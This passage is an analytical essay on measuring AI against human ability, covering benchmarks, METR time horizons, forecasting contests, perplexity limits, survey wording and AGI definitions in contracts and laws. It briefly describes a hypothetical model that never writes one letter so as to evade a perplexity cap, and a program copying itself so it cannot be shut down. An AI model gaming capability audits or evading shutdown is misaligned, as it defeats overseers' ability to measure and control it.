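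A more serious problem is that the benchmarks leave out many abilities. None of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests measured spatial ability, which a thorough intelligence test for people would include. Most of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected came from mathematics, coding, knowledge and tasks for AI agents. The *ADELE technical blog* points out that psychologists needed decades to assemble a sufficiently varied set of tests for people, and suggests that the lack of such a set for AI helps to explain why some studies find three factors and others find one. These studies don't show whether models that are better at coding also tend to be better at comforting a friend or repairing a tap.

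### Jagged profiles

A system has a jagged profile if some of its abilities are far above the human level and others far below it. The image comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes. Consultants who used an AI model did much better on tasks the model could handle, but worse on a task of similar difficulty that it couldn't.

Models still had surprising gaps in their abilities in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) reports on two new benchmarks. In one, models must rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model scored 56 percent. In the other, models play a complex board game repeatedly to test whether they learn from their mistakes, and Epoch AI found little evidence that they do. A person who could rebuild a large program would normally get better at a board game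 with practice.

ScienceBlog (2026) reports that an AI system won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while AI of the same general kind read photographs of analog clocks correctly only about half the time. A clock face can show 720 different times to the minute, so ScienceBlog's comparison to flipping a coin understates this result. It is still poor for a task most schoolchildren can do.

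Haznitrama and colleagues found that a model's score on a single task can depend on how the task is presented. The model had to search for tokens hidden in boxes without opening any box needlessly, and a perfect score was 1. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.989 when it also got a text description, although the text added no information. The format made no significant difference to people. The models in this study date from 2025, so newer ones may do better with pictures.

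AI abilities may look more jagged than they are because of which results get attention. Epoch AI suspects that people take more notice of a benchmark when the best models do badly on it, and a model that is good at two similar things, as expected, gets less coverage. The gaps can also close quickly, so *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* recommends retesting with each new model before repeating that AI can't do something.

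Models can have jagged abilities, strong at some tasks and weak at others, and still show a strong general factor, because they can all share the same gaps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that if jaggedness persists, there would be no single dimension for tracking progress towards AGI. It adds that AGI would still be a coherent idea if defined as matching human experts at all tasks. A jagged machine would not yet meet that definition.

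### What future results could settle

Epoch AI suggests telling a deep world from a contingent one by finding an unusual task that models haven't practised and checking whether their general scores predict how well they do on it. Success on such a task would favour the deep view, and a weak correlation would favour the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what the models saw in training. A developer could run a cleaner experiment by giving one of two copies of a model extra training in coding alone, then testing both on clocks and board games.

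If models' weak abilities (planning, clock-reading and learning from experience) approach the human level as their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise, "more intelligent than humans" will become a better summary of how they compare with people. The phrase will become more misleading if scores keep rising while those abilities hardly improve, even if one component explains 90 percent of the differences between models.

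Comparing models of about the same age would also help, because shared growth over time would inflate the correlations less. Krakauer tried this with four tests. The first component explained 92 percent of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven from the next six months, and 64 percent among four released later, when companies had begun to release models trained to reason at length. Krakauer sees the decline as a sign that AI abilities are becoming more varied, but concedes that four models are too few to confirm it. Testing several dozen models from a single year on a much wider range of tasks would provide far better evidence.

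## What present tests say about machines and humans

Correlations among AI models don't show how any of them compares with people. That comparison requires giving people and machines the same tasks and choosing which people to test.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes its ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed through decades of factor analysis of human tests. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system with 100 points has reached AGI.

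| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5's total of 57 doesn't mean that it had 57 percent of an adult's intelligence. The score also can't show that a machine has surpassed people, because the points for each ability stop at the level of an educated adult. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves famous theorems would score no higher there. On these capped scores, the adult matches or beats GPT-5 in every ability, and so stays ahead however the abilities are weighted. Without the cap, GPT-5 would lead in some abilities,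 and Hendrycks and colleagues call the AIs of 2025 "far smarter on some specific tasks" than educated people.

The weights still affect how close a machine seems to be. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should count as generally intelligent. If storing memories counted for 30 percent and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score 44. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the ten scores because this lets strong abilities make up for missing ones. If we multiplied the scores instead, GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both get zero.

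*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* supports fixing the ten abilities in advance, since a developer can't then drop the ones its system lacks. But it says the definition doesn't make clear whether an AI that performs only when prompted would qualify. The list also leaves out physical skills and specialised professional know-how, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine could do a plumber's or a surgeon's job.

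Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also divides cognition into ten abilities, but it proposes giving the same tasks to the machine and a broad sample of adults. Researchers would then report where the machine falls within the range of human results on each ability. This would avoid the cap, since a machine could score above nearly everyone in the sample, and it would replace an imagined educated adult with real people. Researchers still have to build good tests for abilities such as social understanding.

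### Tests that wear out

François Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles, based on his definition of intelligence as efficient learning, set a narrower task. Each of the original puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7 percent on these puzzles, and the organisers have since released harder versions.

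Some test designers look for puzzles that ordinary people can solve and current models can't, so the puzzles are not a fair sample of everything people can do. If models score low on a new version of such a test, people still have an advantage somewhere, but the designers went looking for that advantage. A high score shows that models have caught up on one kind of puzzle.

Other benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the best score rose from 43.9 percent in 2020 to 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93 percent without cheating. Two models near that limit could have almost the same score even if they differ greatly in ability.

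### Tasks measured by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure with no fixed maximum score. It gives software tasks to people with the relevant skills and rates each task's difficulty by how long they take. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the researchers behind the measure, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes.

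That figure of nearly five hours is how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model worked. It also doesn't mean that the model could take over an engineer's job for an afternoon. Suppose a model completes 95 percent of ten-minute tasks, half of five-hour tasks and a fifth of twenty-hour tasks. Its horizon is five hours, but someone who can tolerate at most one failure in twenty should give it only ten-minute tasks. The people whose times set the five-hour mark finished the tasks, while the model fails at half of them. It may still be the better choice if it is cheap and its failures are easy to spot.

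The measure has also become less precise as models have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, had often guessed how long people would need for them, and was running out of tasks that the best models failed.

METR responded in November 2026 with an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of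 them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These failures suggest a bias in most other tests. Developers improve models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and works best when a computer can check them. Benchmarks also tend to use such answers because they are easy to mark. The abilities that are easiest to test are therefore often the easiest to train, so an average over many benchmarks probably makes machines look better than an average over human work would.

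METR has also estimated how much AI speeds up AI research, an ability that arguments for an intelligence explosion depend on. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data, though Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution probably caused most of the increase.

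The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests another cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in pace, but this happened in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. Data from a third company that adopted such training at a different time would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

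Even if METR is right about the cause, people were still doing part of the work. If AI did half of a laboratory's work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, progress would double, however bad the AI was at the other half.

### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) calls the best AI systems superhuman at finding solutions to open problems in mathematics. By its count, 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four.

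A test made up of open math problems compares a machine with the whole mathematical profession. A problem stays open only if everyone who has tried it has failed, so a machine that solves one has done something no mathematician had managed. But the comparison is lopsided, because the test leaves out everything people have already solved.

Some of the credit also belongs to people working with machines. Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the company's internal Claude models. Like Vinge's doctor with a workstation, a person and a computer together surpassed what people had done alone.

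OpenAI's results from October are better evidence about what models can do with little help. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to a model and published results on 372 of them. The model completely solved about 234 of these (63 percent) and solved special cases of another 27 percent. Computer-checked proofs accompany 42 percent of the results. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

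The model fully solved about 6 percent of the problems, which is astonishing for problems of this kind, though it would be a terrible exam mark. Only 21 percent of the results were counterexamples, so the model did not succeed mainly by searching for a single exception to a general claim. djbinder likewise found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the 300 most-discussed problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

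But people had stated all these problems beforehand. Mathematicians also decide which questions deserve years of work and invent concepts that make later questions possible. Counts of solved problems don't measure how well machines do either of these things.

### Forecasts that nobody can look up

A forecasting contest avoids one weakness of ordinary exams, because no model can have been trained on the answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots in the second quarter of 2025, and the bots were 20 points behind. Scores are logarithmic, so a 20-point gap would arise if the bots gave an event a 50 percent chance, the professionals gave it about 61 percent, and it happened.

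That gap has almost closed. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports that the professionals led the best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In the same example, the professionals would have given the event a 50.13 percent chance and the bots 50 percent.

Individual contests give less certain results because, with fewer questions, luck could easily change the order of forecasters who are about equally good. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people came first and second and an AI third in a Metaculus Cup of about fifty questions. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September.

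The other main comparison is ForecastBench, which tests AI systems against superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* gives its conclusion in the title. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but it reasonably points out that some questions come with a market price, and a machine that follows the price will overreact whenever the market does. It also cites the large lead that professionals held in Metaculus's contests, but the 2026 results no longer show a large lead.

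*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) raises the possibility that a machine and a superforecaster can tie on questions that come with a market price if both stay close to that price. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by August 2026, and none had beaten the supplied market price by more than chance could explain. To find out whether the machine or the superforecaster has more insight, we need questions without a price and questions about events years away.

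Even so, a tie with a team of professionals is strong evidence that machines have surpassed the typical person at forecasting, but not that they have surpassed the best human forecasters.

### Perplexity, a yardstick without people

In November 2026 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the measure, which OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026).

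Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Suppose a model gave probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three words that came next in a text.

1. Multiply the probabilities: 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/64.
2. Take the cube root, because there are three words: 1/4.
3. Turn the result upside down: 4.

A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A model that gave each of the three words a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Researchers often report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Pachocki argues that most of a modern AI's intelligence comes from learning to predict a vast amount of data, and that other techniques mainly harness that intelligence.

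Perplexity may be a good way to follow progress in training, but no point on its scale marks human ability. Predicting the next word of somebody else's computer code isn't a job that people do, and a model could be better than us at it while worse at most things we care about. A limit on perplexity can therefore restrict a model, but to learn how far the model exceeds people, researchers would also have to find out which abilities appear at which perplexity. Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is detached from tests whose results people could act on.

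OpenAI's models show how loosely perplexity and test scores can be connected. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. On Hendrycks and colleagues' test, OpenAI's models more than doubled their score between GPT-4 and GPT-5. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) gives a similar example, in which GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, which follows the stage of training that perplexity measures.

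Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, bases his reply on this. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he calls loss an excellent research tool and publishes Anthropic's own figures. But he objects that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models that anyone can download. At a fixed perplexity, their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index still rose about half as fast as those of the best such models overall. If the same were true of the leading companies' models, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less, since companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

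Perplexity can be gamed because of how it is calculated. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes a hypothetical capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives some correct continuations a probability of zero, so the product of its probabilities is zero and its perplexity is infinite. It would then seem very weak and comply with any perplexity limit. Auditors would notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones. Larsen and colleagues still favour a perplexity limit, preferably combined with other limits.

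Comparisons between companies' models can mislead even when nobody cheats. Models process text as tokens, which can be words or parts of words. If another model splits the three words in the example into six tokens and gives the whole text the same probability of 1/64, we take the sixth root instead of the cube root. Its perplexity is then 2 rather than 4, although it predicted the text no better. A shared test would have to correct for differences in how models split text.

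METR has studied the trend within one company, where such differences matter less. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year at first and then by about 14 percent.

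This doesn't mean that models became more intelligent seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research at once. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR found no matching break in two indexes of capability. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A model can become much better at predicting text without gaining as much from time to think.

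### Which claims hold in December 2026

None of these measures can settle the surpassing claim as people usually word it, but they do settle some narrower versions.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems can solve well-stated mathematical problems that had defeated all mathematicians | True | They have solved hundreds, many with computer-checked proofs |
| AI systems forecast better than teams of professionals | Not established | On short-term questions the two are about level |
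| AI systems surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires | False | They do worse at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of their evaluations useful |
| GPT-5 matched an educated adult on all ten of Hendrycks and colleagues' abilities | False | It scored zero for storing long-term memories |
| AI systems alone do AI research better than a laboratory's whole staff | Untested | The evidence concerns laboratories in which people and AI work together |

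It is harder to judge whether machines meet Bostrom's version, which requires superiority in virtually all domains of interest. Their failures on judgement tasks are evidence that they don't, although "virtually all" allows some exceptions. Anyone who says that machines already meet it has to explain why the current gaps in memory and judgement matter so little.

For much of ordinary life, there are almost no test results that compare machines with people. Present tests don't cover raising a child, comforting a friend or running a hospital for ten years. Some of those comparisons would be slow or unethical to make. The main obstacle to testing a company's programs against its staff at AI research would be the cost.

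## How the choice of words changes forecasts, contracts and laws

Forecasters, companies and lawmakers can't wait for such tests, so they have to describe a human level in words. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023, gives an idea of how much the wording matters.

One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group estimated when "full automation of labour" would be feasible, meaning that people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions excluded work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, and both concerned feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts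 gave high-level machine intelligence a 50 percent chance of being feasible by 2047, but full automation of labour did not reach 50 percent until 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks. If machines can drive a lorry, load it and fill in the paperwork, they can do a lorry driver's job. Any further skill needed to combine those tasks counts as another task. Full automation should therefore be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers predicted it would come 69 years later.

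Two earlier surveys in the series found the same gap. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the 2016 survey of 352 researchers gave a forecast of 122 years until full automation.

| Survey | 50% chance of machines doing every task | 50% chance of automating every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

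ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast for when machines could do every task moved 13 years closer. Asking about occupations instead of tasks changed the forecast by about five times as much.

Grace and colleagues don't know why researchers gave later dates for automating occupations than for automating tasks. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, researchers had to estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and to name a job that might be among the last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further away. Some researchers may also have thought that "occupations" included physical work and "tasks" didn't. Giving both groups the same introduction would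 test some of these explanations.

Replacing "intelligence" with tasks or jobs doesn't guarantee a stable forecast, because forecasts can change with how the question is asked even when the definition stays the same. Some researchers gave the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 percent chance of being feasible, and their combined answer was 17 years away. Others gave the chance that it would be feasible by certain years, and their answers implied 34 years.

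The forecast dates are now outdated. The same researchers gave AI an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, and OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026, after three years. But the gap between the forecasts produced by the two wordings is still a reason to quote such forecasts carefully. A minister planning pensions could have used the 2023 survey to argue either that full automation was likely within a working lifetime or that hardly anyone alive would see it.

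### Whether AGI has already arrived

The dispute over whether machines already match human intelligence has a similar cause. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that they do in a Nature commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent.

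They rely on an accumulation of evidence instead of a single decisive test. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their three tiers:

- The Turing-test tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- The expert tier requires gold-medal results in olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
- The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few people achieve.

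Chen and colleagues think the best language models have passed the Turing-test and expert tiers. They don't require the superhuman tier for AGI, since few people would pass it either. Even if they are right, it doesn't follow that machines will surpass human intelligence, because a machine can have general intelligence in their sense without surpassing people.

Yann LeCun doesn't consider such models intelligent, since he counts only solving new problems without prior training as intelligence. He and Chen and colleagues could agree on every result, from olympiad medals to misread clocks, and still disagree about AGI, because Chen and colleagues treat a medal as evidence of general intelligence, while LeCun can treat it as possible evidence of practice. LeCun also denies that human intelligence is general, whereas Chen and colleagues start by assuming that it is. *Does AI Already Have Human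 Level Intelligence?* (2026), a page of notes on their article, quotes them as setting LeCun's view aside because it is "too disconnected from most AI discourse". That is a reasonable way to keep a short article on its subject, but it doesn't answer his objection.

Chen and colleagues do disagree with LeCun on a factual question, which is how well models cope with problems unlike those they trained on. Later in 2026, AI systems solved open mathematical problems. This is evidence for Chen and colleagues, since nobody had the answers to put in the training data. LeCun could reply that the models had practised on a lot of similar mathematics. But every mathematician has done the same, and if any prior training disqualified a solution, people would hardly ever show intelligence either. His standard needs a limit on how much practice is allowed, much as Chollet's definition needs a measure of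 experience.

Whether the models can reason practically is also partly a factual question. They failed to design useful evaluations for METR, which is evidence that they aren't competent at open-ended work. This evidence isn't decisive, because most educated adults couldn't design a good AI evaluation either.

The disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is more plainly about the definition. They require the ability to store long-term memories, which GPT-5 lacked, but none of the three tiers mentions it. Further experiments on GPT-5 would not settle whether AGI requires that ability.

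Chen and colleagues complain that some sceptics respond to each new success by predicting that machines will fail at something slightly harder. That is a fair criticism of people who change their standard whenever a machine meets it. It doesn't apply to Hendrycks and colleagues, who published a list and a pass mark that can be used to judge later models.

Opinion polls don't settle the matter. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites a March 2025 survey in which 76 percent of leading researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. That was a forecast about one method, and the models have improved a great deal since. A researcher could also have agreed with Chen and colleagues about what the models could do but still answered "unlikely" because they thought AGI required more.

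Most of this dispute is about definitions. If both sides said "models pass doctoral-level exams but don't remember last week", they would argue much less. They would still disagree about how well models handle unfamiliar and open-ended work, but researchers can test that.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI and Microsoft made a licence depend on the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft would have lost its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, which made the term's vagueness especially troublesome.

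The companies tried several ways of deciding when AGI had arrived:

| Date | Arrangement | What somebody would have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI licenses some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner | Whether a system is AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work |
| 2023 | AGI requires systems able to earn the maximum profits owed to the earliest investors, about $100 billion | How much profit the systems could generate |
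| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an independent expert panel verifies it | Whether the panel agrees |
| April 2026 | Microsoft's licence runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft through 2030 | The date |

The 2023 terms were not public. The Information reported them in December 2024, from documents that OpenAI had given to investors.

Profit is easier to count than intelligence, but it can be a poor measure of how capable a machine is. A company might earn $100 billion from a mediocre assistant with a billion subscribers, or invent a machine that outperforms everyone and give it away. Like definitions of transformative AI, the profit test measures a system's effect. It also wasn't fully precise. The systems only had to be able to generate the profits, so somebody might have had to estimate future earnings.

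The panel needed only the authority to settle whether AGI had been reached, not a definition that everyone would accept. But two equally competent panels could have reached different verdicts, so the choice of members might have mattered as much as the evidence. The companies also limited how much depended on the verdict by setting an end date. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.

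In February 2026 Microsoft and OpenAI said that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. Two months later they amended their agreement again. Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, reports that OpenAI could now offer all its services through any cloud provider. Microsoft's licence became non-exclusive, and the revenue payments are now capped and continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

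Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that in September OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company's new model, Astra, could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. Under the earlier terms, that remark might have started a dispute over the licence, but now that the dates are fixed, neither company needs to know whether the model qualifies.

### A ban on machines that match people

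Lawmakers can't avoid the threshold so easily if they want to forbid crossing it. On the day of Brockman's remark, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules.

Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two definitions of what they would ban. The first covers AI systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", for example by overthrowing the American government.

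The performance definition is much easier to meet than Bostrom's, because a system that matched people in a broad range of domains would fall under the ban. The summary doesn't specify which people, or how many domains make a broad range. If Chen and colleagues are right, the best language models probably meet this definition already.

A small change in wording can change what a law bans. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes the banned system as one that "exceeds human cognitive ability". The sponsors' own wording would also ban a machine that only matches human ability, which the report's wording would allow. Individuals who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, so a developer would need to know which wording applied.

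The bill also bans systems with certain "precursor" traits. In November 2026, *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, an article in the magazine Reason, objected that this ban would cover existing systems. The sponsors describe a narrower purpose. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders' Senate office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies from "building machines humans cannot control". A defender could add that a law meant to prevent superintelligence has to apply before anyone builds it, so it must cover some systems short of superintelligence.

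That is a reason to set an early threshold, but not to base it on matching people in many tasks. A program could outdo most people at exams, translation and chess and still stop whenever its operator told it to, while a program worse at all three could copy itself to computers where nobody could shut it down. If control is the concern, the law would do better to name the abilities that threaten it. The sponsors' summary does this elsewhere, listing "subverting shutdown commands" among the capabilities whose removal the new agency would supervise. Evaluators can test for that without deciding what counts as human cognitive performance.

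### One name for every kind of AI

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He had let his social media followers choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super intelligence" won 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*).

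The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the executive order changes the federal government's term for AI but not which technologies the law covers. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order defines Super Intelligence by referring to the existing legal definition of AI in *15 U.S.C. § 9401*, which is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make "predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments".

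A program that suggests films meets this definition, so the order counts it as a Super Intelligence, although nobody thinks it surpasses people at much. The sentence "we have built super intelligence" is therefore trivially true in a federal press release, but it is a major claim in Bostrom's sense. Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made this objection a week before Trump signed the order, pointing out that the term already described hypothetical machines that exceed human capabilities.

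Both uses appear in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The article quotes Trump calling the new name "a much more accurate term", and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, on the difficulty of controlling a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". Wang's "1000x smarter" requires a scale of intelligence with a true zero, but nobody has such a scale.

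So far the new vocabulary has mostly caused confusion. Giella found federal web pages that use both terms. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu expects Congress to reserve "SI" for models near or above "the high bar of super intelligence". In *AI by any other name?*, Dickey points out that organisations with AI governance programmes have to follow the new vocabulary while legal definitions remain unchanged. A bank, for example, might have one rule for "AI" and another for "SI", with a single program that falls under both.

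The larger risk is that two federal laws could end up using nearly the same word for very different things. According to Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), the order gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact. The conflict could arise if Congress adopted a definition as broad as the order's. Each law could define its term clearly enough for a court, but a voter who heard that Congress was banning superintelligence might reasonably wonder whether the ban covered film recommendations.

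### Computing power and revenue as triggers

California and New York regulate advanced AI without comparing it to people. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Its strictest requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses computing power and the same revenue figure. Both states require large developers to publish safety frameworks. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York.

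A company can tell from its accounts and computing records whether the law applies to it. It can't avoid the law by arguing that its model isn't really intelligent, and an official can't stretch the law to cover a model just because it seems clever. This certainty helps both sides, but it extends only to who has to comply, and somebody must still judge what counts as a critical safety incident.

However, computing power and revenue are only loosely connected to danger. Suppose one developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a clumsy model, and another finds a method that is three times as efficient and gets a better model from 0.4 × 10^26. The law would cover only the clumsy model. A revenue threshold exempts small firms that could hardly afford the paperwork, but also a new laboratory with plenty of investors and no customers. Altman and Brockman's proposed limit on perplexity would have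 a similar gap.

Lawmakers can revise a numerical threshold as methods improve, though a legislature may take years to do so. They can also use the threshold only to decide which developers must test their models for named abilities, such as finding flaws in software or evading shutdown. The test results would then determine what those developers may release. Smaller developers could still escape testing, so a regulator would need the power to test any model it had good reason to suspect.

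How precise a law needs to be depends on what happens to the people it covers by mistake. If California's law wrongly covers a harmless model, the developer has to publish an unnecessary document. If the Sanders and Casar bill wrongly covers one, the developer could lose the company and go to prison. Failing to cover a dangerous model could be worse than either mistake, which is the best argument for a broad ban. But a developer facing 20 years in prison still needs to know in advance what the law forbids.

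## Whether changes in perception and experience can be measured

Describing AI by its effects on perception and experience avoids ranking machines against people, but the resulting claims can be just as vague as claims about intelligence. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Being Human in 2035* collects forecasts of this kind. Ray Schroeder, a retired professor, expects that "we will become less selfish", while Jonathan Grudin thinks people may become like drones in an ant colony. Neither man specifies which people will change, by how much, or how to measure it. A testable version of Schroeder's forecast might be that American adults will give strangers more of a $100 prize in 2035 than they did in 2025.

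To test the proposal, we have to separate four things that can change independently. For example, a news feed can fill up with AI-made pictures without changing how its readers feel.

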